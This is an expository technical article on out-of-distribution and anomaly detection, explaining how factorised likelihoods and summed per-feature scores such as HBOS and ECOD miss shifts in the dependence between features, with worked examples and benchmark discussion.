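# Out-of-distribution detection using joint likelihoods and their factorisation

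## Likelihood scores, features and independence

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution of a model's training data. A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object will still return one of its ten labels for a medical scan, so engineers may add a detector alongside it to flag such inputs. An OOD input can belong to a class that was absent from training, or to a familiar class under unfamiliar conditions, such as a new camera. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the first case semantic shift and the second covariate shift. They frame detection as a hypothesis test of whether a single input x came from the training distribution P or from some other distribution Q. Inputs from P are in-distribution (ID).

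Most detectors reduce the evidence about x to a single number, the score, and flag x when the score passes a threshold. Some compute the score from the classifier's outputs, some from activations inside the network, and some with a generative model, which models how the inputs themselves are distributed. In each case, the detector takes as input a list of coordinates, called features, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image, or the activations of a layer.

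### Thresholds and AUROC

A detector can err by flagging an ID input (a false alarm, or false positive) or by letting an OOD input through (a miss). Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose four ID inputs get the scores 2, 3, 5 and 7, and three OOD inputs get 4, 6 and 8. Flagging scores above 5.5 catches two of the three OOD inputs but also flags one of the four ID inputs. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all three OOD inputs but flags two of the four ID inputs.

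Benchmarks usually summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) more usefully interpret the area as the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random ID input, with ties counting half. The toy example has twelve such pairs. The OOD score of 4 is higher than two ID scores, 6 is higher than three and 8 is higher than all four, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A perfect detector reaches 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the score carries information about the difference but ranks the inputs the wrong way round.

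An engineer cannot predict a detector's false-alarm rate from its AUROC alone, because AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds and a working detector uses one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, therefore also reports the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies. For eight of its nine kinds of anomaly, the same detector ranked first on both measures. For the ninth, the detector with fewer false alarms had the lower AUROC.

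If Q were known, an optimal score for each input would be the likelihood ratio, the input's density under Q divided by its density under P. Q is usually unknown beforehand, so many detectors use only P.

### From a joint likelihood to a sum

The simplest method that uses only P is to fit a model p to the training data and treat inputs with low probability under p as suspect. The score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the joint likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to all the features of x together. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) credits this proposal to Bishop (1994).

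For continuous features, p(x) is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1 and depends on the units. A density over heights shrinks by a factor of 100 when the heights go from metres to centimetres. Dauncey and colleagues recoded twenty small photographs from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and value, which leaves the pictures unchanged. The log-density shifted by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the photograph, so recoding the colours can change how images rank by likelihood.

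A table with yes-or-no columns avoids that complication. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2021) mentions a record of a dog with the values male, puppy and pregnant. A simpler example is a hypothetical register of adult dogs in which half are male and a tenth are pregnant. These two figures are the marginals, which each describe one feature alone. The joint distribution gives how often each combination occurs.

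| Dog | Joint probability | Product of the marginals |
|---|---|---|
| Male, pregnant | 0 | 0.05 |
| Male, not pregnant | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Female, pregnant | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Female, not pregnant | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Two features are independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. Their joint distribution factorises, meaning that it equals the product of the marginals for every combination of values, if and only if they are independent. Sex and pregnancy are not independent, so a model that multiplies their marginals wrongly gives a pregnant male the same probability as a pregnant female, 0.05.

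The register also illustrates two kinds of anomaly. A dog with a recorded weight of 400 kg is a point anomaly, since checking the weight column alone will find it. The pregnant male is a collective anomaly, since "male" and "pregnant" are both ordinary values and only their combination is wrong. Foorthuis observes that an analyst can treat the features as independent and examine them one at a time to find point anomalies, but has to examine them jointly to find collective ones.

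Terminology varies for anomalies in which ordinary values combine oddly. Foorthuis would call the pregnant male a multivariate anomaly, and *Do Deep Neural Networks Contribute to Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2022) uses "contextual" for two series whose values are odd only when taken together. In work on time series, a collective anomaly is usually a run of records. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of a bank customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week, when one such withdrawal would be normal. "Collective" is a convenient word for all of these, whether the values belong to one input or to several.

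Likelihood models nearly always work with logarithms, partly because a product of thousands of small probabilities is too small for a computer to store. The logarithm of a product is a sum. If the n features of an input are independent under the model, then

log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = log p₁(x₁) + log p₂(x₂) + … + log pₙ(xₙ),

where each pᵢ is the marginal of feature i. For the pregnant male the product model gives log 0.5 + log 0.1, about −0.69 − 2.30 = −2.99 in natural logarithms, which is log 0.05 up to rounding. Nothing in the sum depends on more than one feature at a time. So under independence the joint log-likelihood is itself a summed per-feature score, and a detector that uses it gets exactly what it would get by scoring each column separately and adding up.

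### Sums that do not need independence

It would be a mistake to conclude that every log-likelihood with one term per feature assumes independence. The chain rule of probability breaks up any joint distribution at all:

log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The bar means "given". This is also a sum of n terms, but the later terms depend on the earlier features. For the pregnant male, the chain rule multiplies the probability of a male, 0.5, by the probability that a male is pregnant, 0, and correctly gives 0. Autoregressive models, which predict each feature from those before it, compute their likelihoods this way. Whether a sum can reflect a combination of values depends on what each term takes as its input, not on the number of terms.

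A subtler confusion arises because features can be independent given a class label but dependent overall. Suppose that half of the dogs in another register belong to a large breed and half to a small one. A dog of the large breed is heavy with probability 0.9 and tall with probability 0.9, independently, and for the small breed both probabilities are 0.1. The joint probability of the two features therefore factorises within each breed. Over the whole register, half of the dogs are heavy and half are tall, so if the features were independent, a quarter of the dogs would be both. The actual share is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, because a heavy dog probably belongs to the large breed and is therefore probably tall.

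The same thing happens in generative models. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe a version of Glow, an image model, with one bell-shaped distribution for each class. Even if the coordinates are independent within every class, they are generally dependent once the classes are pooled. So a detector that adds up per-feature terms within each class and then averages the resulting probabilities over the classes is not a summed per-feature score, and it can respond to some combinations of feature values that such a score would ignore.

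Sums also appear when a model scores many inputs together. *Training Normalizing Flows from Dependent Data* (2022) describes the standard case, in which the inputs in a data set are independent draws from one distribution and the log-likelihood of the whole set is the sum of their individual log-likelihoods. This is factorisation across inputs, and the features inside each input may still depend on one another. For example, separate draws from the first register are independent of each other even though sex and pregnancy are not. Conversely, littermates in a batch are not independent inputs, whether or not their features are independent. The difference matters for detection because some detectors judge one input at a time while others judge a group. Zhang and colleagues call these point-wise and group anomaly detection.

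### Flows and autoencoders

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so it would be unrealistic to model the raw pixels as independent. Two common kinds of generative model instead describe the image by a new set of coordinates, called latent coordinates, and give these a factorised distribution.

A normalising flow is an invertible network that turns an input x into a vector z with equally many coordinates. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain the name: samples flow through a sequence of small transformations, and the direction from data to latents "normalises" the data into a prescribed simple distribution, often independent standard normals. The likelihood is exact:

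log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|.

J is the matrix of partial derivatives of z with respect to x, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes volume around x. When the latent coordinates are independent standard normals, Zhang and colleagues write the first term as a constant minus half the sum of the squared coordinates.

In *NICE*, Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) explicitly sought a transformation that makes the components of the data independent. Each layer splits its input into two halves, keeps the first, and adds an arbitrary function of the first to the second. Subtracting the same function inverts the layer, and the layer does not change volumes. At least three such layers are needed for every coordinate to influence every other, and they generally used four, followed by a fixed rescaling of each coordinate. As a result, the determinant term is the same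 for every input, and the log-likelihood is a constant plus one term per latent coordinate. This makes it a summed per-feature score in the latent coordinates but not in the pixels, since each latent coordinate can depend on the whole image. *Recurrent Estimation of Distributions* (2017) points out that the transformation alone then has to capture all the correlations in the data. Later flows such as Glow also rescale coordinates by amounts that depend on the input, so their determinant term varies between images.

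The training objective pushes the latents towards independence. Fitting by maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two, taken under the data distribution. Papamakarios and colleagues show that this divergence is unchanged when both distributions pass through the flow. Fitting the model to the images is therefore the same as fitting the latents of the training images to the prescribed distribution. If that distribution is a product of normals, a perfect fit makes the latents independent. A perfect fit is possible in principle, although real networks only approximate it. By the chain rule, replacing each feature with its cumulative probability given the features before it turns any sufficiently smooth distribution that is positive everywhere into a set of independent uniform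 variables.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network maps an input to a distribution over latent vectors, which usually have far fewer coordinates than the input, and a decoder network maps a latent vector back to a distribution over inputs. Decoders commonly treat the pixels as independent *given* the latent vector, but the pixels are still dependent overall, as with the breeds. The exact likelihood is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on it. This bound is a reward for reconstructing the input minus a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to a fixed prior, typically independent normals.

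That penalty includes a pull towards independence, among other terms. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits its average over the training data into the information that the latent vector carries about the input and the divergence of the pooled latent vectors from the prior. For a prior that factorises, *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) splits the second part into the divergence of each coordinate's marginal from its prior and the total correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. An ordinary VAE's objective therefore penalises dependent latents, but the latents may remain dependent if this improves reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty. Chen and colleagues proposed a variant that penalises dependence more heavily. In both flows and VAEs, the pressure towards independence applies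 only to the latents of training inputs, so the objective does not constrain how the latents of inputs from Q vary together.

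## What a factorised likelihood can and cannot detect

Suppose that the features are independent under the training distribution P, so that its density is p(x) = p₁(x₁) × … × pₙ(xₙ), and that a detector has learned this density perfectly. OOD inputs can come from any distribution Q. If the detector still fails to separate Q from P, the cause is the use of the likelihood as the score, since there is no estimation error. We can see when this happens by comparing log p(x) with the log-likelihood ratio, log [q(x)/p(x)], which would be the best score if Q were known.

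### Splitting the likelihood ratio

Let q₁, …, qₙ be the marginals of Q. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by their product, then taking logarithms, gives

log [q(x)/p(x)] = Σᵢ log [qᵢ(xᵢ)/pᵢ(xᵢ)] + log [q(x) / (q₁(x₁) × … × qₙ(xₙ))].

The sum contains one marginal term per feature, which compares how probable that feature's value is under Q and under P. The final logarithm, the dependence term, compares Q with a distribution that has the same marginals as Q but independent features, so it does not involve P. If a shift does not change any marginal, every marginal term is zero for every input, and the dependence term is the only evidence of the shift.

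For continuous features, the dependence term is the logarithm of the copula density of Q. *Copula-based Kernel Dependency Measures* (Póczos, Ghahramani and Schneider, 2012) describes how to obtain a copula by replacing each value with its cumulative probability, so that a height at the 90th percentile becomes 0.9. Each feature is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the copula is the joint distribution of these percentiles. It is uniform over the unit cube exactly when the features are independent. *Discovering Association with Copula Entropy* (2019) gives the formula for densities, in which a joint density is the product of its marginal densities and its copula density. Changing a feature's units does not change its percentiles, so it does not affect the copula.

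For discrete features, we can skip the percentiles and use the ratio directly. In the register of adult dogs from the previous section, a tenth are pregnant females, and the product of the marginals is 0.05. The dependence term for a pregnant female is therefore log(0.10/0.05) = log 2 ≈ 0.69. For a non-pregnant female it is log(0.40/0.45) ≈ −0.12, which is negative because that combination is slightly rarer than independence would imply.

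### The KL decomposition

Averaging the split over inputs drawn from Q turns the left side into KL(Q‖P), the KL divergence from Q to P. Each marginal term becomes the divergence between the two versions of one feature. The dependence term becomes the total correlation of Q, written TC(Q), which is by definition the KL divergence from Q to the product of its marginals:

KL(Q‖P) = TC(Q) + Σᵢ KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ).

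Zhang and colleagues state this result as a theorem for a standard normal P, because they apply it to the latent coordinates of flows. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Cook, 2025) proves it for any P whose features are independent and identically distributed. However, the features only need to be independent. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning* (2021) writes the same split for any factorised distribution and credits it to Chen and colleagues' work on variational autoencoders.

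A KL divergence is never negative, so a change in the marginals cannot cancel a change in dependence. The dog register has a total correlation of 0.075 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If P had the same marginals as the register but independent features, the entire divergence would be 0.075 nats.

Cook gives a cleaner example, in which three balls are drawn from a set of six, two of each of three colours. If each ball is put back before the next draw, the colours are independent. If the balls stay out, each draw taken alone still has a one-in-three chance of each colour, but the draws depend on one another, since drawing a red ball makes a second red less likely. With the first procedure as P and the second as Q, the marginal divergences are zero, so the whole KL divergence, which Cook computed as 0.248 bits, is total correlation. Someone who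 recorded only how often each colour came up on each draw could not tell the two procedures apart, however many draws they watched.

### Why the likelihood ratio is the benchmark

Flagging every input with the value x catches a further share q(x) of the OOD inputs and wrongly flags a further share p(x) of the ID inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to catch as many OOD inputs as possible while wrongly flagging at most 5% of ID inputs. The values with the largest ratio q(x)/p(x) add the most detections relative to false alarms, so the detector should flag values in decreasing order of this ratio until it reaches the 5% limit.

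By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test at a given false-positive rate catches more inputs from Q than one that thresholds the likelihood ratio. The ratio's ROC curve therefore lies on or above every other score's curve. This gives the ratio the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, and Paplhám and colleagues point out. The log-likelihood ratio has the same ROC curve and AUROC, because taking the logarithm preserves the order of the scores.

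The lemma compares two fully specified distributions, but someone building a detector seldom knows Q. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), a paper on searches for new particles, notes that no single test is most powerful against a whole family of alternatives. With two bits, for example, Q might make them always agree or always differ, and the best score against one is the worst against the other. The ratio's performance is therefore an upper limit on what a detector could achieve against a particular Q, but the ratio does not by itself show how to build a detector when Q is unknown.

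Scoring by −log p(x) amounts to choosing a constant alternative q, because the ratio q(x)/p(x) then ranks inputs exactly as −log p(x) does. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) accordingly shows that thresholding the training density gives the best possible AUROC when OOD inputs are uniform in the chosen representation. When the features range over a box, they are independent under the uniform distribution. The likelihood score is therefore the best test against an alternative with independent features, and there is no reason to expect it to do well against a Q that differs from P only in the dependence between features.

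### The average log-likelihood depends only on the marginals

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whether or not the terms are independent. Since log p(x) is a sum of one term per feature,

mean of log p(x) under Q = Σᵢ (mean of log pᵢ(xᵢ) under Qᵢ).

The right-hand side depends on Q only through its marginals. If Q and P have the same marginals, inputs drawn from either have the same average log-likelihood, even if, for example, the features are independent under P and identical copies of one another under Q.

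In the decomposition, dependence increases the divergence between Q and P, but it also reduces the entropy of Q, so the mean log-likelihood does not change. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) shows that the mean log-likelihood under Q equals −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q), where the entropy H(Q) is the average of −log q(x) and measures how spread out Q is. *Mutual information is copula entropy* (Ma and Sun, 2008) shows that the joint entropy is the sum of the marginal entropies plus the entropy of the copula, which is minus the total correlation. Dependence therefore increases the KL divergence by TC(Q) and decreases the entropy by the same amount, and the two changes cancel in the likelihood.

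The same holds for any summed per-feature score s₁(x₁) + … + sₙ(xₙ), whether the functions sᵢ are log-probabilities, squared distances from a mean or the outputs of small neural networks. The average of such a score under Q depends only on Q's marginals, however the functions are tuned and even if they are trained on examples from Q.

A popular remedy for unreliable likelihoods is to divide p(x) by the density r(x) of a reference model R, which might be a model of images in general. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy then cancels from the average log-ratio, leaving KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P). If the reference model also factorises, both divergences contain the same TC(Q), which cancels too, so a reference model can only help with dependence if it doesn't factorise.

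A marginal shift does not always lower the average log-likelihood either. Zhang and Wischik give the example of a single feature that is standard normal under P and normal with a much smaller variance under Q. The inputs from Q sit near the peak of p, so they have higher likelihoods on average than training inputs, and a detector that flags low likelihoods ranks them as less anomalous. The average log-likelihood can also stay the same when a marginal changes. If a feature is standard normal under P but takes only the values −1 and 1 under Q, with equal probability, its mean square is 1 under both distributions, so the mean of log p is also the same.

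### Two bits that always agree

In the smallest example of a pure dependence shift, P is uniform on two bits, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/4. Q gives 00 and 11 probability 1/2 each. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under both distributions, but under Q the two bits are always equal.

Every input has the same likelihood under P, 1/4, so a likelihood score ties on all inputs and has an AUROC of 0.5. The likelihood ratio of Q to P is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatched one. An input from Q always has a ratio of 2, while an input from P has a ratio of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The AUROC of the ratio is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, counting each tie as half. This is the highest AUROC possible for a single pair, because half of the pairs from P match by chance.

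The best possible detector improves quickly as the number of pairs grows. Suppose an input consists of ten independent pairs of this kind. All ten match with probability 1/1024 under P and with probability 1 under Q. A detector that flags an input when all ten pairs match therefore catches every OOD input, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The likelihood is still the same for every input, 2⁻²⁰, so the AUROC of the likelihood score stays at 0.5.

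### What can still change: spread and shape

Equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, because a score's distribution can change around a fixed mean. The variance of a summed per-feature score under Q is

Var(Σᵢ sᵢ) = Σᵢ Var(sᵢ) + 2 Σ_{i<j} Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ).

The variances of the individual terms depend only on the marginals. The covariances between terms are zero under P, since its features are independent, but they can be positive or negative under Q. So if P and Q have the same marginals, the variance of the sum changes by twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of terms under Q.

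A larger spread can make the likelihood score much worse than guessing. Suppose that under P, a machine has ten alarms, each active 10% of the time, independently of the others. In a new environment, Q, a common cause sets off all ten together 10% of the time, and otherwise none are active. Each alarm is still active 10% of the time, so the average number of active alarms is still one. The likelihood under P falls with every extra active alarm, so a detector that flags low likelihoods ranks inputs by how many alarms are active. All ten are silent only 35% of the time under P, but 90% of the time under Q. Most OOD inputs therefore have a higher likelihood under P than most ID inputs, and the AUROC is 0.26.

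A typicality test scores an input by the distance between its log-likelihood and the training average, so it treats unusually high and unusually low likelihoods alike. For the alarms, its AUROC is 0.69, compared with 0.84 for the likelihood ratio. The test can respond to dependence between features because this distance, unlike the factorised log-likelihood, is not a sum of one term per feature. But the score depends on the input only through the log-likelihood, so the test can detect only dependence that changes the log-likelihood's distribution. For the two fair bits, the log-likelihood is constant, so a typicality test does no better than the likelihood.

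### A hundred weakly correlated features

Real features are rarely perfect copies, so a more realistic example has many weakly correlated features. Let x consist of 100 normal features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The features are independent under P, but every pair has a correlation of 0.1 under Q, as if each feature contained a small amount of one shared random quantity. A scatter plot of any two features under Q would look like a round cloud.

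For normal distributions with unit variances, total correlation is minus half the logarithm of the determinant of the correlation matrix, a special case of a formula in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020). Here the determinant is 0.9⁹⁹ × 10.9, so the total correlation is 4.02 nats. This is also the average log-likelihood ratio for an input from Q, and it corresponds to a factor of about 56 in favour of Q.

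The log-likelihood under P is a constant minus half the sum of the squared features, so flagging low likelihoods means flagging large sums of squares. The sum has a mean of 100 under both distributions, but its variance is 200 under P and 398 under Q. Under Q, the squares of any two features have a covariance of 0.02, which is twice the squared correlation between the features, and the 9,900 ordered pairs together add 198 to the variance.

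By contrast, the sum of the unsquared features has mean 0, with variance 100 under P and 1,090 under Q. Each ordered pair of features adds the correlation, 0.1, to the variance under Q, rather than twice its square, 0.02. This difference is large when correlations are weak. The sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a useful score must use its square or absolute value. The squared sum contains the product of every pair of features, which makes it a collective detector.

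| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sum of squares (equivalent to −log p) | 0.47 |
| Distance of the sum of squares from 100 | 0.57 |
| Square of the summed features | 0.81 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.86 |

The likelihood score is slightly worse than chance because of the shared quantity under Q. This quantity is usually small, which makes the features a little smaller than usual, but occasionally it is large, which makes the sum of squares much larger. The two effects balance in the mean sum of squares, but more than half of the OOD inputs fall below that mean.

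For these two distributions the log-likelihood ratio works out as

4.02 − 0.0556 Σᵢ xᵢ² + 0.0051 (Σᵢ xᵢ)².

It rises when the sum of the features is large and falls when the sum of their squares is large. The square of the features' sum performs close to the optimum on its own, but only because all the correlations are positive. Multiplying fifty of the features by −1 makes their correlations with the other fifty negative. The total correlation is still 4.02 nats, and the likelihood and the likelihood ratio perform as before, but the variance of the features' sum under Q drops from 1,090 to 90, and the AUROC of its square drops to 0.48. A detector of this kind needs either advance knowledge of which features vary together or enough data to learn it.

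### Averaging over a batch

Collecting more inputs from the same source does not solve the problem if the detector averages the sum of squares over them. Suppose a batch comes entirely from P or entirely from Q. As the batch grows, the average settles towards 100 in both cases. Its standard deviation shrinks by the same factor under both distributions, so it remains √(398/200), or 1.41, times larger under Q.

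For two normal distributions with the same mean, a draw from the wider one is farther from the mean than a draw from the narrower one with probability (2/π) arctan r, where r is the ratio of the larger standard deviation to the smaller. With r = 1.41, this probability is 0.61. The AUROC of the two-sided likelihood test therefore levels off near 0.61, and increasing the batch size from a thousand inputs to a million does not improve it.

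The average log-likelihood ratio, by contrast, has a different mean under each distribution. The mean is 4.02 nats under Q and −1.02 nats under P, where it equals −KL(P‖Q). *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the closed form used to calculate this divergence. As more inputs are averaged, the spread around each mean shrinks while the gap of about 5 nats stays fixed, so the AUROC approaches 1. Even the simpler squared total, averaged over ten inputs, has an AUROC above 0.999.

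The plateau at 0.61 comes from averaging, which discards information in the individual log-likelihoods. Within a large batch, the variance of the sum of squares would be close to 398 instead of 200, so an engineer could detect the shift by measuring it. This would work less well than measuring the correlations directly, because the variance depends on their squares.

### When adding up is the right thing to do

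If the features are also independent under Q, the dependence term is zero for every input, and the log-likelihood ratio is exactly a sum of one term per feature. No collective detector can outperform the best such sum. This applies, for example, to a shift that slightly raises the values in every column of a table but leaves the columns independent.

Summing is very effective against shifts of this kind. If Q moves the mean of each of the same 100 independent normal features from 0 to 0.2, a single feature has an AUROC of only 0.56. The likelihood ratio is equivalent to the sum of the features, which has an AUROC of 0.92 because its mean moves from 0 to 20 with a standard deviation of 10.

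But detection depends heavily on which terms are summed. The sum of squares, and therefore the likelihood under P, has an AUROC of only 0.58 on the same shift. The sum's mean rises from 100 to 104, which is small next to its standard deviation of about 14. The likelihood score doesn't use the direction in which the features moved, so it adds up deviations in both directions, most of which are noise. Factorisation doesn't cause the poor result, because the best score is also a sum.

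Whether to use a summed score therefore depends on the shifts that an engineer expects. A miscalibrated sensor mostly changes marginals. A broken link between sensors, or a generator of fake records that gets each column right but not the relations between them, mostly changes dependence. Many shifts change both, and a good summed score can then detect the change in marginals but not, on average, the change in dependence.

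### Dependence that pairs of features do not show

The variance formula and the squared total both rely on pairs of features, but some dependence does not show up in pairs. Let P be uniform over all combinations of three bits, and let Q be uniform over the four combinations with an even number of ones: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Under Q, any two bits take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so they are independent. Yet any two bits determine the third. This is a parity constraint, which computers use to check for errors in stored data.

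Because every pair of bits is independent, the covariance between any function of one bit and any function of another is zero. The variance of every summed per-feature score, like its mean, is therefore the same under P and Q. A detector that uses the full covariance matrix of the features cannot distinguish P from Q, however much data it estimates the matrix from. The likelihood ratio is 2 when the number of ones is even and 0 when it is odd, and its AUROC is 0.75, the same as for the two matching bits.

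In this example, the distribution of a summed score can differ between P and Q only in shape. The number of ones under P is 1 or 2 three-quarters of the time and 0 or 3 otherwise. Under Q it is 2 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. Both distributions have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, and ranking inputs by the number of ones gives an AUROC of 0.53. The two-sided score, distance from 1.5, has the same distribution under P and Q, so its AUROC is 0.5.

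Cook's decomposition locates the divergence by splitting total correlation into contributions from pairs of features, triples, and so on up to all the features at once. For the parity constraint, the pairs contribute nothing and the triple contributes the full 1 bit. For the three coloured balls, the pairs contribute 0.189 of the 0.248 bits and the triple contributes 0.059.

Some of these contributions can be negative, so they are not shares of a whole. Ma and Sun give the dependence between two normal features with correlation ρ as −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is 0.005 nats for a correlation of 0.1. The hundred correlated features form 4,950 pairs, which contribute 24.9 nats in total. The total correlation is only 4.02 nats, so the groups of three or more features must together contribute about −21 nats. Much of the information in each pair is also in other pairs, and the negative contributions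 correct for counting it repeatedly.

Checking for higher-order dependence takes a lot of computation. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples, and the numbers grow quickly for larger groups. A practical detector therefore has to check only certain kinds of dependence. An exact parity constraint is probably an unusually bad case for a detector that checks only pairs. How often pairwise tests miss real shifts is an empirical question.

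### When the training features are dependent

So far P has had independent features. If it does not, its own log-likelihood contains a dependence term:

log p(x) = Σᵢ log pᵢ(xᵢ) + log [p(x) / (p₁(x₁) × … × pₙ(xₙ))].

The average of this term under Q depends on how the features vary together under Q, so the true joint likelihood can respond to changes in the dependence between features. A detector that adds up the marginals of P, as some detectors for tabular data do, discards the term, so its average score cannot respond to those changes.

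If we swap P and Q in the two-bit example, the training bits always agree and the OOD bits are independent. Half of the OOD inputs are then mismatched pairs, which have probability zero under P. The joint likelihood has an AUROC of 0.75, the same as the likelihood ratio. Adding up the marginals gives every input the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

In general, suppose that Q keeps all the marginals of P but makes the features independent. The mean of log p(x) is then lower under Q than under P by TC(P) + KL(Q‖P), which is positive whenever the features of P are dependent. With 100 normal features that have correlations of 0.1 under P and none under Q, the difference is about 5 nats. The joint likelihood then has an AUROC of 0.68, and the summed marginals have an AUROC of 0.53. A two-sided test on the summed marginals does worse than chance, at 0.43, because this time the training scores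 are more spread out and the OOD scores cluster around the average.

Fitting a joint model helps when OOD inputs break regularities in the training data, but it can make detection worse when they follow those regularities more strictly. If the correlations are 0.1 under P but 0.2 under Q, the mean log-likelihood rises by about 5 nats, and the AUROC of a perfect joint likelihood falls to 0.30. This happens because inputs from Q lie mainly in the direction in which the training data vary most, where p is comparatively high. Modelling the dependence in the training data corrects a false assumption of independence, but even a perfect model of P gives no information about the dependence in Q.

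## Detectors that add up scores, and how they have fared

Many widely used detectors score an input by adding up one term per feature. They are fast, they need no labelled anomalies, and an analyst can see which feature raised the score. Features in real data are rarely independent, so the practical question is how many anomalies these methods miss by ignoring dependence.

### Histogram and tail scores for tables

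Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, build a histogram for each column and scale it so that its tallest bar has height 1. An input's score is

HBOS(x) = Σⱼ log [1/hⱼ(xⱼ)],

where hⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of the bar that contains the input's value in column j. With bars of equal width, this is −log p(x) under a product of marginals, up to a constant. Goldstein and Dengel assume independence openly, as a trade of precision for speed. In the register of adult dogs, both sexes have bars of height 1 and the bar for pregnancy has height 1/9. A pregnant male and a pregnant female therefore both score log 9, about 2.2, although the register contains no pregnant males.

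In *ECOD* (2022), Li, Zhao and colleagues replace the histograms with tail probabilities, so there are no bins to choose. Let Lⱼ be the share of training values in column j that are at or below the input's value, and Rⱼ the share at or above it. ECOD computes three sums:

- −Σⱼ log Lⱼ, which is large when many values are unusually low;
- −Σⱼ log Rⱼ, which is large when many values are unusually high;
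- a sum that uses Lⱼ for columns with a long left tail and Rⱼ for the rest.

The score is the largest of the three. The method treats the columns as independent when it multiplies the one-column probabilities. It could instead estimate how often all the columns are this low (or this high) together, but that takes far too much data when there are many columns.

The score in *COPOD* (2020), an earlier detector from the same group, does not model dependence either, although the detector's full name includes "copula". COPOD starts from the fact that any joint cumulative probability is a copula applied to the marginal ones, and then uses the same kind of sums as ECOD. The sum −Σⱼ log Lⱼ is minus the logarithm of a product, and that product equals the copula only if the columns are independent.

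The largest of three sums is not itself a sum of one-column terms, so its average can change when only the dependence between columns changes. Suppose a table has two columns, both with a long right tail, and every training row has the same percentile in both. In the outliers, the second percentile is 100 minus the first. A training row is either low in both columns or high in both, so one of the sums includes two extreme values. An outlier is low in one column and high in the other, so each sum includes only one. The average score is 3.39 for training rows and 2.00 for outliers, and the AUROC is 0.21, whereas a joint model would separate the two groups perfectly.

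The version of ECOD in PyOD, a popular Python library, takes the larger tail term in each column and then adds these terms up. Its score is therefore a true sum of per-feature scores, and its AUROC in the same example is exactly 0.5.

### Benchmarks that alter the dependence

*ADBench* (2022), by Han, Hu and colleagues, compares 30 detectors on 57 datasets and creates synthetic anomalies of known types. For its "dependency" anomalies, it fits a copula model to the normal rows of a real dataset and draws new normal rows from the fitted model. It then draws the anomalies from the same marginals with the dependence removed. The features are therefore dependent in the training data and independent in the anomalies, which is the reverse of the case in which P has independent features. Among the unsupervised detectors, kNN did best on this type. It scores a row by its distance to the kth nearest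 training row, which depends on all the columns at once.

Two benchmarks from 2026 also start from dependent inliers. *MACRODATA*, by Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), contains 2,446 datasets, 800 of them synthetic, with between 2 and 100 columns. For some of these, they draw each row as a vector of percentiles from a copula and convert the percentiles to values with a separate marginal for each column. They make a "dependence outlier" by inverting some percentiles, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, or by permuting them between columns. Either change leaves a uniform percentile uniform, so the marginals stay the same.

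The fourteen detectors they tested do not include HBOS, ECOD or COPOD, but the effect of an inversion on a summed score is easy to calculate. Suppose ten normally distributed features form five pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair, and the outliers have one feature of each pair inverted. The bell curve is symmetric, so an inverted value stays the same distance from the centre and gets the same HBOS term. The sum therefore does not change for any input, and its AUROC is 0.5, while the true joint likelihood has an AUROC of 0.95. With skewed marginals, an inversion changes individual terms, which can alter the spread of the sum but not its mean.

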